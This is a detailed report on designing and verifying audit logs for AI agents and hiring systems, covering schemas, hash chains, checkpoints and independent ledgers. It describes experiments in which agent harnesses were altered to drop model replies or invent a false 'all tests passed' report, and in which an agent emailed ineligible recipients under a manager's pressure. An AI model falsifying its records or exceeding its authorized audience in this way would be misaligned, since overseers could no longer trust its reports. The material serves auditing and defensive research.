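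Individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment, comes closer to a rule about events. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, define it as one form of robustness. For a model D and two inputs x and x′, they require that

if distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, then distance(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ.

In the hospital's case, two nurses whose applications differ by no more than ε should receive scores that differ by no more than δ. Before looking at the results, someone has to choose both limits and decide how to measure the difference between two applications.

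Gupta and colleagues show that a single pair of decisions that breaks this rule proves that the model breaks it. A log with no such pair does not prove that the model is fair, because an unfair pair may not have come up yet. The hospital could therefore settle a claim about its October decisions by comparing every pair of applicants, but a claim about the program itself needs tests on applications that nobody has submitted. The log is still needed alongside those tests, because models trained with leading methods for robustness still broke the rule often when the researchers monitored their decisions.

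#### Rules that turn on meaning

Mishra and colleagues could not at first reduce four policies to fixed rules. These included a ban on disclosing internal pricing and a requirement for explicit confirmation before a booking. Checking the second can take judgment, even though it sounds like a rule about an event. When a customer types "sounds good", someone has to decide whether that counts as explicit confirmation. A button labelled "confirm booking" would remove most of the doubt. Designers can sometimes change a system so that reviewers can check a fact instead of interpreting what someone meant.

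Where they can't, even people who read the same policy disagree. Two people separately labelled Im's 120 conversations for policy compliance and agreed on only 65 per cent of them. They then met and decided to count an agent as compliant if its final result was, even if it had corrected missteps on the way. Agreement rose to 74 per cent, but much of that could be chance because both now called most conversations compliant. They scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. None of the four automatic methods Im compared did better than a rule that called every conversation compliant. The labellers were Im and a colleague from the same organisation, and a larger group with more training might agree more often.

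Im advises turning each clause of a policy into a test on particular events where possible, and separating out the parts that need interpretation. An audit could then give a verdict on the testable parts and a named person's judgement on the rest, without merging them into one score.

If the hospital's rule requires recruiters to give a reason for each rejection, a program can check that the field isn't empty. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) calls this conformance and separates it from three further questions. The first is whether the reason is specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. The second is whether it is the reason the recruiter actually had, which requires evidence from outside the record. The third is whether the rejection was right, which is a question about the applicant. A good record of a wrong decision is valuable because it lets someone find the mistake.

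#### What an approver understood

No log records what a person understood when they clicked "approve". Brömme makes this point about an approval record with every technical protection, including a fingerprint and an outside timestamp. These can show that the record is unchanged and existed by a certain time, but not that the person grasped the consequences. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limits and remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Zhao notes that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness.

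Users may often approve actions they don't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files, so approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorised whatever code the script contained. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

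A log can still provide indirect evidence. If a recruiter opened 200 applications in ten minutes, they can't have read them properly. If they kept each one open for ten minutes, they may have read it or may have been away from their desk. Timing can therefore undermine a claim of careful review but can't establish one. An auditor who needs more evidence would have to interview the recruiters or test them with planted errors.

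### The risk of narrow claims

An organisation that has to fix its claim in advance has a reason to choose one that is easy to meet. The auditable version of the hospital's claim covers only nursing posts and replaces "looks at" with "opens and records a decision". The hospital could pass this audit while its recruiters clicked through rejections without reading them and the ranking program marked down older applicants. Passing would then draw attention away from the more serious risk.

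The IAASB's standard addresses this problem. It lets a practitioner examine one part of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that part, but the report may then need to say that it doesn't cover the whole. The practitioner may also need to consider whether the organisation has left out more significant programmes with worse results. Criteria written for one engagement are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its intended users. Under the standard, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped choose the criteria.

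A narrow claim at least shows what it leaves out. "A recruiter looks at every rejection" does not distinguish opening an application from reading it. Comparing it with the auditable version makes that difference visible. Brandes goes further and requires each decision record to state what the decision does not establish, because people tend to read "accepted" as "true". Brömme's format for claims about evidence has a similar field for limitations.

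This reply holds only if readers see the limits, and a press release saying only that an independent audit supported the hospital's claim about human review would leave them out. The hospital should therefore publish its original promise, the auditable version and a list of exclusions next to the verdict. The list would start with every post outside nursing and with whether recruiters read the applications they opened. Applicants or their unions should also have a say in what the claim covers.

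## Choosing the events and fields to record

An auditable claim specifies the records needed to settle it, but someone still has to decide what each entry contains. The most reliable method is to work backwards from the rule. The team writes down the rule and lists the questions a checker must answer. It then works out which fields are needed to answer them, which events produce those fields, and who should write each entry. A team that starts from whatever its software already records will probably end up with a log designed for fixing faults rather than checking compliance.

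Suppose the insurance firm adopts this rule for its email agent: before an email leaves the firm, a signed-in employee must approve its recipient and attachment. The log needs a field for almost every phrase in this rule.

| Words in the rule | Question | Fields | Event | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "leaves the firm" | Is the recipient outside the firm? | Recipient's address | Delivery | Mail gateway |
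| "before" | Which came first? | Time of each event | Approval, delivery | Authorization server, mail gateway |
| "signed-in employee" | Who approved? | Account name | Approval | Authorization server |
| "its recipient and its attachment" | Does the approval cover this email? | Address and attachment fingerprint, in both entries | Approval, delivery | Authorization server, mail gateway |

The harness does not appear in the last column. It could write all of these fields, but then the firm would again have only the agent's own software as a record of the click. The harness's log is still useful for other questions, such as what the agent tried to send before it succeeded.

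### A schema for the email agent

The firm has two more rules. The agent may send only documents marked as shareable, and if a policy check blocks an email, an employee must look at any rewritten version. Repeating the exercise for all three rules gives a schema of thirteen fields. Not every entry fills every field, since an approval, for instance, has no delivery result.

| Field | Question it answers | Writer |
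|---|---|---|
| Time | Did the approval come before the email? | Each component, from a shared clock |
| Event type | Is this a request, a check, an approval or a delivery? | Component that writes the entry |
| Correlation identifier | Which entries in the other logs concern this email? | Harness creates it, the others copy it |
| System version | Which model, agent, tool definitions and controls were running? | Harness |
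| Policy version | Which text of the rule applied? | Policy check |
| On behalf of | Who gave the task, and through which agents did it pass? | Sign-in system, harness |
| Tool and arguments | What did the agent ask for, to whom and with which attachment? | Harness for the request, gateway for the email itself |
| Category | Is the document shareable, and is the recipient outside the firm? | Document store, gateway |
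| Sources | Which files and searches supplied the content? | Harness |
| Grant | Which approval covers this recipient and attachment? | Authorization server |
| Decision | Did the check allow, block, hold or change the email? | Policy check |
| Earlier attempt | Did the agent try this before, and what happened? | Policy check |
| Result | Did the email leave the firm? | Mail gateway |

A tool call's arguments determine what it does. A log entry containing only "send_email" and "accepted" would look the same whether a claim summary went to an adviser or to a newspaper.

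The decision field needs more than two possible values. Tallam lists six outcomes besides allowing or denying an action: a control can pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the arguments, defer the action or roll it back. If a control can modify an email's arguments, the log needs to include both the version the agent requested and the version the tool received. Otherwise a reader could blame the agent for a recipient that the control set.

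The "on behalf of" field may be the hardest to fill. An employee may give a task to a planning agent, which passes it to a second agent, which calls a tool. Tallam observes that existing authorization software typically keeps only the most recent caller in this chain. Even Aegis, the monitoring software that Nian and colleagues describe, records the component that made the call and its session but not the full chain.

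The version field is easy to fill in but also easy to forget. In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) classify the ways in which companies' AI systems fall short of the AI Act. One category is logs without a usable link to the system version. Others are missing events, missing fields, short retention, and manual or partial logging. The paper also lists six fields as mandatory: system identifier, time, input reference, output, operator and risk flags. The Act itself prescribes such a list only for biometric identification. A log with only those six fields would not show whether the firm's approval rule was followed, because it would contain neither a grant nor a policy version.

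For a decision system, the events to record come from the stages of the decision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages in a hiring program: the program extracts information from each CV, converts it into numbers that it can compare with the job description, scores the applicant and draws up a shortlist, and then a person decides. The hospital's sample entry covers only the score and rank. If the program missed a nursing qualification when it read the CV, the entry would show a low score without the reason. Reviewers therefore also need an entry for the extraction stage to check a rule that the program must consider every stated qualification.

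Punzi and colleagues warn that a company that builds hiring software on another company's general-purpose model may lack the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance. It could log its own software's version number correctly and still not know that the underlying model had changed. Changing the log can't solve this problem, so the contract with the model's supplier has to cover it.

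### Why one missing field can defeat a whole log

Nian and colleagues state the point about missing fields formally. Take a rule π that a machine can check, and call the set of fields needed to check it F. Let S be the steps whose entries could help decide the rule, including any approval steps. If some field in F is absent from the entries about every step in S, then

π(log) = ⊥,

where ⊥ means undecidable. The proof takes a few lines. To decide the rule, the log as a whole must contain every field in F. If no entry contains one of them, neither does the log as a whole.

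This argument does not depend on the number of entries, and leaving out a single field can prevent checks on many rules. Without the recipient's address, the firm could not check its approval rule, a ban on writing to competitors or a limit on how often the agent contacts one client. Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", but it is a good reason for designers to check the list of fields before considering the volume of entries.

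The missing field can come from any log that covers the same action. If the harness omits the recipient but the gateway records it, a checker with both logs can tell whether the rule was followed, as long as a correlation identifier or equivalent links the entries. The firm therefore doesn't need a single log with all thirteen fields.

The proposition is a little too strict for compound rules. Suppose a single rule requires every attachment to be both approved and shareable, and the log doesn't record approvals. The proposition, read literally, makes this rule undecidable. But if the log shows that the agent sent a document that wasn't shareable, the agent broke the rule whether or not the document was approved. Splitting the rule in two avoids the problem because each half then has its own required fields and its own verdict.

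### Measuring what a schema captures

Nian and colleagues propose several measures of how useful a log is for auditing. Three bear directly on the choice of events and fields:

- **Coverage** = relevant actions with at least one usable field in the log ÷ all relevant actions
- **Fidelity** = the average, over the actions in the log, of (required fields present ÷ required fields)
- **Decidable policies** = rules that the log can decide ÷ all rules

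The required fields in the fidelity measure are those needed to reconstruct what the action did to the outside world.

Suppose the agent sends ten emails, and five fields are needed to reconstruct each one: tool, sending account, recipient, attachment fingerprint and result. Log A has an entry for every email but records only the tool and the result. Log B has entries for only eight of the emails, but each entry has all five fields and the grant. The firm has four rules: the agent must never call the file-deletion tool, it may write only to listed advisers, each attachment needs a grant that names it, and each document must be shareable.

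| Measure | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.00 | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| Fidelity | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.00 |
| Decidable policies | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |

Log A has the fields needed to check only the rule on deletion. Log B has the fields for every rule except the one on shareable documents, and it does better on two of the three measures. But the two emails missing from Log B could break any of the rules, so reviewers can use it to find violations among the eight recorded emails but not to support a claim about all ten. Log A could support the claim that the agent never called the deletion tool, if an independent record confirmed that no action was missing. Averaging the three measures would hide this difference.

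Nian and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each measure but give no guidance on how high it should be. They also measure how much of a run's structure the log shows, because an agent may go through phases such as retrying or waiting for approval. They use two numbers for this because a log that covers nine of ten phases may have missed one step or a thousand.

#### What the experiments tested

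Nian and colleagues have not calculated these measures for a deployed system. They report three separate experiments, all with tools that they developed themselves.

In the first, a program scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The researchers treat these problems as indirect evidence because they think a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The raw counts may also be too high. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting marked 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad permissions.

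In the second experiment, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless tool calls. Its logging matters more for schema design. Aegis saved the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision for each call it intercepted, with the small delay already described. It also recorded allowed, blocked, waiting and approved calls as distinct states. Most of the fields in the firm's schema are therefore practical to record when the action happens.

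The third experiment examined what investigators can recover when the log is gone. The researchers had each agent leave a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words, then tried to identify which of four to six agents had written each part of a joint text. They attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. In a harder test, with every agent identifier removed, the figure was 21 to 25 per cent, while rival methods reached about 4 per cent at most. The method helps to establish who wrote something, but not whether that agent followed a policy. Later analysis cannot restore a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere.

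### Categories and relations between events

A log can describe each event in detail and still not show how the events are connected. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record needs two features to answer a yes-or-no question about particular events, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment. It must assign the events to the categories that the law or policy uses (Janssen calls this typing). It must also contain the relation the answer depends on, such as whether one event supplied the data for another, or whether a permission was still valid when the agent used it.

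Janssen's main example is an information barrier, a rule that keeps people who know about an unannounced deal apart from people who trade. Agent A is allowed to read confidential documents about the deal, which are stored in a deal room. Agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. Suppose the log shows that A read file 17 at 10:02 and that B sent message 52 at 10:09. Both agents stayed within their permissions. The barrier failed only if something from file 17 reached message 52, and the log doesn't show whether it did.

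An auditor would need both the relation and the categories to determine whether confidential text reached traders. With the relation alone, the auditor could see that text from file 17 went into message 52, but not that the file was confidential or that the message went to traders. If the log recorded only the categories, it would show a confidential file and a message to traders seven minutes apart, but not whether the file contributed to the message, so the auditor would have grounds for suspicion but not for a finding.

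Reviewers can't check a claim that a person could have stopped an action if the log records only the action. The log also needs to record who had the authority to intervene and how long they had to do so.

In the insurance firm's schema, the category and sources fields provide these two features. Janssen accepts any "functionally equivalent form", so the firm could keep the categories in a separate register of documents instead of copying them into every entry. It would then have to keep old versions of the register, because a document that is shareable in December may not have been shareable when the agent sent it in October.

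The sources field is harder to get right. The harness can record which files were in the model's context when it wrote a message, but the model may not have used all of them, in which case the record would overstate the flow of information. The record would miss other flows entirely, such as when a person reads one screen and types into another, or when a summary loses its references. Janssen limits the criterion to flows that the software can capture.

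The wording of the barrier also affects whether anyone can check compliance from a log. Under a strict version, message 52 must be the same as it would have been if the deal room had contained something else. Nobody can check this from a log, because it requires comparing the actual run with one that didn't happen. Under a more practical version, the software labels confidential data when an agent reads it, keeps the label on anything derived from it, and looks for labelled content in messages to traders. Reviewers can check this from a single log, provided it includes the labels.

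To demonstrate the criterion, Janssen defines a bare log as one without categories or relations, then shows that it cannot be used to answer questions that depend on them. This is close to being true by definition. How often real logs are this bare remains uncertain, since an expert might infer a lot from file names and message texts. Janssen has planned a test in which three panels of experts judge the same cases. The first panel would see only the actions, times and permissions, the second would also see how information flowed, and the third would see both the flows and the legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial. The July 2026 version of the report has no results from this test.

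### Field lists that already exist

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working draft on agent identity called AIMS. It grew out of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors come from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. Zhao found that the September 2026 version sets seven minimum fields for audit records, which include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine the action's effect.

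A conforming entry could therefore record that the claims agent asked to send an email without recording the address. Without another log, reviewers could not tell whether the agent had followed any rule about recipients. Zhao notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, does ask for arguments such as the address to be logged in its list of the main risks for agents.

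AIMS is stricter about approvals. It accepts a click in the agent's own interface as authorization only if a grant from the authorization server backs it. It lets each organisation set its own policy, so the insurance firm would still have to write the rule and record the version in force.

In *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, Munoz (2026) proposes that each authorized action produce a signed record tied cryptographically to the exact request the agent sent, so that a different request produced later would fail the check. If the record held only a fingerprint of the request, the firm would also have to keep the request itself, because nobody can read arguments such as an address from a fingerprint.

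OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software makers common names and formats for the data their programs record. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* list the name of the model that answered as "Recommended", but the messages sent to the model, which can include the arguments of earlier tool calls, as only "Opt-In". A firm that leaves out the opt-in fields may know which model it used and how much text it processed, but not whom the agent wrote to.

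*The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a TinyFish company publication, points out that the conventions also lack fields for who authorized an agent and under what limits, which an auditor needs to know. They do include the agent's identifier, name and version, which a developer can use to identify the software that ran. The firm could adopt OpenTelemetry's names for the fields they have in common and add its own for the grant, the policy version and earlier attempts.

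#### Fixed lists in cars

Vehicle regulators have been more willing to prescribe the contents of a record. The US rule on crash recorders, 49 CFR Part 563, lists the data that a recorder must store if a carmaker fits one, including the car's speed, its braking and whether the driver wore a seat belt. It also sets the sampling rate, range and accuracy of the values. The recorder must also store whether it saved the complete file. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires a timestamped entry when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre.

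Fixed lists suit cars because every car has a speed and brakes, and investigators ask much the same questions after every crash. Agents' tools vary much more, but the events in Regulation 157 mostly concern who was in control and when, which matters for any agent under human supervision. A comparable list could apply to agents with any tools, requiring an entry whenever an agent asks for approval, a person gives or refuses it, a control blocks an action, or someone stops the agent.

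### Two cases

#### An agent whose searches left no record

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated an agent at a fictional asset manager in Hong Kong with 38 staff. The agent had to email quarterly results to people who were existing clients, counted as professional investors and had consented to marketing. Of the 415 invented people in the contact database, 14 met all three conditions in the main comparison. A simulated manager then sent up to six messages pressing for more recipients, without telling the agent to ignore a condition.

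The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions stated the three conditions, and in 13 of 15 when they said only that it helped with client communications. In the worst of those 13 runs, it reached 220 people. In each of the 30 runs, the agent made at least one search that left out a condition.

Each email had the right figures and a suitable closing, so a compliance officer who read them one by one would have found nothing wrong. The violation was in the choice of recipients. In the runs without extra controls, the firm could have shown a regulator the sent emails but no record of the searches. Voroshilov's own software did log every search. The firm's lack of search records is an assumption of the scenario, not a finding about small firms.

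The case still shows a likely mistake in choosing events. A team that logs only actions with an outside effect will leave out searches, because a search changes nothing. But checking a rule that limits whose data an agent may use requires knowing whom the agent looked up, so the log needs an entry for each search with its filter and the number of results. Voroshilov adds a ledger that compares the authorized audience with the actual one at each step. The ledger did not change the agent's behavior, but it gave the firm evidence to show a regulator, including records of when the agent resisted the manager's pressure. Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

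#### Thirty-two hours and one missing field

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) is a study of a start-up with about ten developers that makes AI software for industrial training. Its products are not high-risk under the AI Act, but its managers wanted to prepare. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, which gave the researchers unusual access but gave Jarvers a stake in the outcome.

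Two developers installed Langfuse, an open-source program that records what an AI application does. The work took about 32 person-hours over two days. A configuration problem used up the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more because a customer was waiting for a delivery. The program was useful immediately. When a customer reported an error, the team could now trace what had happened instead of relying on the customer's often incomplete description.

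The log identified the customer organisation behind each use but not the individual person. Article 12's requirement to identify the people who verify a result applies only to remote biometric identification, so the company broke no rule. But it couldn't have used this log to check a claim that a named person had reviewed a particular output. Identifying individuals would have required changing how users sign in as well as how the software logs, and might have conflicted with data protection.

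The team wanted a logging tool for debugging before anyone mentioned Article 12, and the organisation's name is usually enough for debugging. If the developers had started from the rule on verification, they would have asked, before installing anything, who verified the result. The 32 hours are also a poor guide to how much work a full schema takes, because they cover only one tool in one small company, with no second writer.

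### Agreeing on the schema and changing it

The engineers who maintain the harness know what it can record, but they should not approve the schema alone. The person responsible for the policy has to confirm that the questions match the rule. The teams that run the mail gateway and the authorization server have to agree to write their fields and keep them. Whoever will check the log should approve the schema too, since that person will discover any gap. In a firm like Voroshilov's, which has a compliance consultant for two days a month, one person may have to fill several of these roles.

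Before signing, the parties can test the schema with invented entries. Someone writes the entries that a violation would produce, such as an email whose attachment differs from the approved one, and gives them to a colleague without saying whether they show a violation. If the colleague can't tell whether the agent broke the rule, the schema lacks a field. The test takes an afternoon. If nobody notices the missing field until a year later, the cases from that year that depend on it can't be decided.

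Schemas also change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to OpenTelemetry's generative AI fields in each of five successive releases. One release replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A reviewer who searched for the old name after the update would find no entries and might conclude that the agent had been idle. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still have the status "Development", so more changes are likely.

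When field names change, OpenTelemetry advises tools to keep using the old names until the user opts in to the new ones, so that existing software doesn't break. Two programs in the same firm may then record the same fact under different names. Each log entry should therefore state its schema version, and the firm should keep every old version and record when each change was made, why, and who approved it. If a schema changes in mid-October, anyone making a claim about that month has to name both versions and explain how their fields correspond.

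A schema can also require too much data. OpenTelemetry at first recorded each message in a conversation as a separate event, but Greptime reports that long conversations produced so many events that people struggled to search and connect them. The project now allows a single record for the whole exchange. Full copies of emails and files also create a second store of personal data that the firm must protect. Janssen predicts that adding more entries without categories and relations will bring diminishing benefits, though nobody has tested this either.

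Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, limiting fields to those the policies need, removing sensitive text, or replacing it with a fingerprint. They have not established which of these methods preserve enough for an audit, and the answer depends on the rule. A fingerprint of an attachment is enough to check that the agent sent the file an employee approved, but not whether the file contained a client's medical history. When a team wants to drop a field to save money or protect privacy, it can trace the field back to the rules that depend on it and ask the people responsible for those rules whether they can do without a verdict on compliance.

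## Checking that the log is unaltered and complete

A log can contain every field its rules require and still mislead an auditor. Someone may have changed or deleted an entry after the software wrote it (a failure of integrity), or the software may never have written the entry (a failure of completeness). Cheap, well-tested tools exist for integrity, but completeness is harder to check because an unwritten entry leaves nothing in the log to examine.

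### Exposing changes to the log

The attachment fingerprint in the sample email entry is a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a different one. If the harness stores a hash next to each entry, a reader can recompute it and detect an edit that left the old hash in place. But someone editing the entry could also replace the hash, or delete both the entry and its hash, and this check wouldn't detect either change.

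A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the usual formula:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, ‖ means "joined to", SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value.

Suppose the insurance firm's log has three entries about one email, and a manager wants to hide that a policy check blocked the email. The manager changes "blocked" to "allowed" in the second entry. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

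| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks to email summary.pdf to the adviser | 4b0d | 4b0d |
| 2 | Policy check: blocked | 91ce | 2f68 |
| 3 | Mail server accepts the email | d72a | a915 |

If the manager changes only the text, a reader who recomputes the second hash gets 2f68 but finds 91ce in the log. If the manager replaces that hash as well, the third hash no longer matches, because the harness computed d72a from 91ce. But the manager can recompute the third hash too. The log then ends in a915 and every link is correct, so a reader who has only the log can't tell that it was changed. A program could rewrite a much longer chain in the same way.

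A signature makes it harder to rewrite the chain undetected. The harness signs the newest hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A manager without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a915. But the engineers who run the harness may have the key and could sign the rewritten chain. Signatures also don't prevent someone from cutting off the end of the log. If the harness signs every hash, a log cut off after the second entry still ends in a hash with a valid signature.

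The remaining tool is a checkpoint. The firm creates one by giving another party a copy of the newest hash. If the firm's auditor received d72a at 13:06, the manager's version won't match it, and neither will a log that stops after the second entry. The auditor learns nothing about the emails from the hash alone. A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the firm handed it over, so someone could still rewrite later entries.

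| What happens | Chain alone | Signed chain | Chain with an outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an early entry and leaves the later hashes alone | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone without the key edits it and recomputes the chain | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone with the key does the same | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed, if the checkpoint is later than the entry |
| Someone cuts off the newest entries | Hidden | Hidden, if every hash has a signature | Exposed, if the checkpoint covers them |
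| The harness never writes an entry | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested some of these cases on a simulated log of 10,000 events, altered at ten positions, including the last two. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed those to the final entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 exposed these as well. The paper also tested a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version was internally consistent, so only comparison with an outside checkpoint exposed the second one.

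The checkpoints went onto a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. At the assumed fees, 1,000 checkpoints covering 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At one event per second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to rewrite entries before the next checkpoint. A checkpoint every ten seconds would raise the cost for the same events on the low-cost network to about $23.

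A blockchain is useful when two organisations in a dispute have not agreed on who should hold the checkpoints. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that parties with an agreed auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a public log of hashes. The insurance firm could send its auditor the newest hash every hour. The firm would still have to keep the entries, because nobody can reconstruct a lost log from its hash.

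### Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

A hash chain covers whatever the harness writes, true or not. Dai and colleagues tested this by modifying the harness of aider, a coding agent, to keep a hash chain over its own record. They made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never produced, reporting that all the tests had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the false records after the harness wrote them.

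Harnesses also lose events when nobody tampers with the log. SWE-agent, for example, dropped tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. Zhao notes that the AIMS draft on agent identity requires audit records to be tamper-evident. A hash chain would have made the SWE-agent records tamper-evident, but it would not have restored the missing calls.

#### Two histories and one log

Zhao proves that an agent's own log can't support a claim about all its actions, such as the claim that every external email in March had a valid grant.

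1. In one possible history, the agent sends emails A and B, both with valid grants. The log has two entries.
2. In another, the agent also sends email C without a grant, and the harness doesn't write an entry for it. The log has the same two entries.
3. An auditor who reads only this log has identical evidence in both cases, so any fixed decision rule must give the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore answer "undecidable".

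Signatures, chains and checkpoints for the agent's log don't help, because email C doesn't change any of them. Likewise, if only the agent's chat window records the employee's approval click, the records could be the same even if nobody clicked.

The argument assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit an action but never logs one that didn't happen. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter their records. Finally, it assumes that if an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

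These assumptions may fail in a real firm. Employees share passwords, and the gateway team may report to the same director as the agent's team. Its log would then be independent of the engineers but not of the firm. An outside auditor checking the firm's own promise should ask whether anyone could order both teams to change their records. The assumption that the harness never invents an action is also optimistic, since Dai and colleagues made a harness invent text with only a small modification.

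For the same reason, a claim is easier to contradict than to support. The claim about March is contradicted if the gateway recorded even one email as the agent's and the authorization server's complete log has no grant for it. To support the claim, the firm needs a record that would have shown any violation, and it has to set up that record before March begins.

An independent record may not be enough, because Zhao proves only that support is impossible without one. The auditor also needs a reason to believe that every relevant action had to pass through the independent writer.

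### Whether a careful reader can find the gaps

Even if software can't detect an omission from the log alone, an attentive reader might notice that the recorded events are inconsistent. Dai and colleagues tested this and examined whether current frameworks give readers a better way to detect omissions.

In all sixteen frameworks, only the harness wrote records, so an outsider had to trust them. Thirteen kept nothing suitable for an audit. The other three kept a log to which the software only added entries, and one of them also computed a checksum over its log. On a finer scale, fourteen frameworks either had no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation. The study's human check of the models' verdicts didn't cover these findings. The study left out closed-source products such as Claude Code.

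To test readers, the researchers took 115 records of coding runs and altered a copy of each in one place by removing, rewriting or inventing a passage. They revised their alteration program until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not identify the altered one better than chance. A second model did slightly better, at 61 per cent. Three models and twenty people then read the records. Each model saw one version at a time, and three people read each version and decided by majority vote.

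The last column below is a calculation from these rates. It assumes that someone has altered one record in ten.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered | Share of alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 18% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% | 29% |

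Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records. An auditor who followed up every flag would find nothing wrong in about four cases out of five. Sonnet's flags were more reliable, but it missed half the alterations. It was no better at detecting large alterations than small ones.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. The researchers gave Sonnet and DeepSeek the aider records that were missing a reply, along with honest records of the same tasks, and asked directly whether each was faithful. Sonnet flagged as doubtful 7 of the 14 incomplete records and 5 of the 13 honest ones for which it gave a usable answer. DeepSeek flagged more of the honest records (11 of 14) than of the incomplete ones (8 of 14).

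The invented sentence was easier to catch, but only when the reader was looking for it. When asked whether the record was faithful, Sonnet flagged a problem in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11. When asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet quoted the invented sentence every time as the agent's own report.

The models also overstated how many of their answers rested on something other than the agent's own words. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and say which answers had such support, and a mechanical rule then checked who had written each passage. Sonnet overstated the share of supported answers by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek by 46 and Gemini by 55. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore use the log's format, not the model's description, to identify who wrote each passage. Newer models may detect more rewritten passages, but no reader can detect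 a reply that was removed without leaving a trace in the log.

### Adding a second writer

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings by running programs and changing files. Dai and colleagues kept a second record of both activities, which they call a ledger. A proxy outside the harness logged every request to the model and every reply, and another process logged each program that ran and each file that changed.

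A short program then compared the harness's record with the ledger to find omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and invented or rewritten passages, which appeared only in the record. The comparison exposed all 28 of the falsified aider records whose hash chains had passed verification.

The strictest test used 84 new runs with a third vendor's model, GPT-5.5. The researchers fixed every comparison rule before the first run, as an auditor would have to. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewritten passages and 29 of 30 omissions. The check for inventions and rewritten passages flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 unaltered records, but these had real gaps where SWE-agent had dropped the model's tool calls. To show that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers compared clean records with the ledgers of other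 runs, and the program flagged every one.

An earlier test shows why the rules need a trial period. It found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's final tool output never goes back to the model, which is harmless. Adding more exceptions reduced the false alarms to one. A firm that starts matching its logs should likewise expect many harmless mismatches, and should decide how to treat them before an audit depends on that decision.

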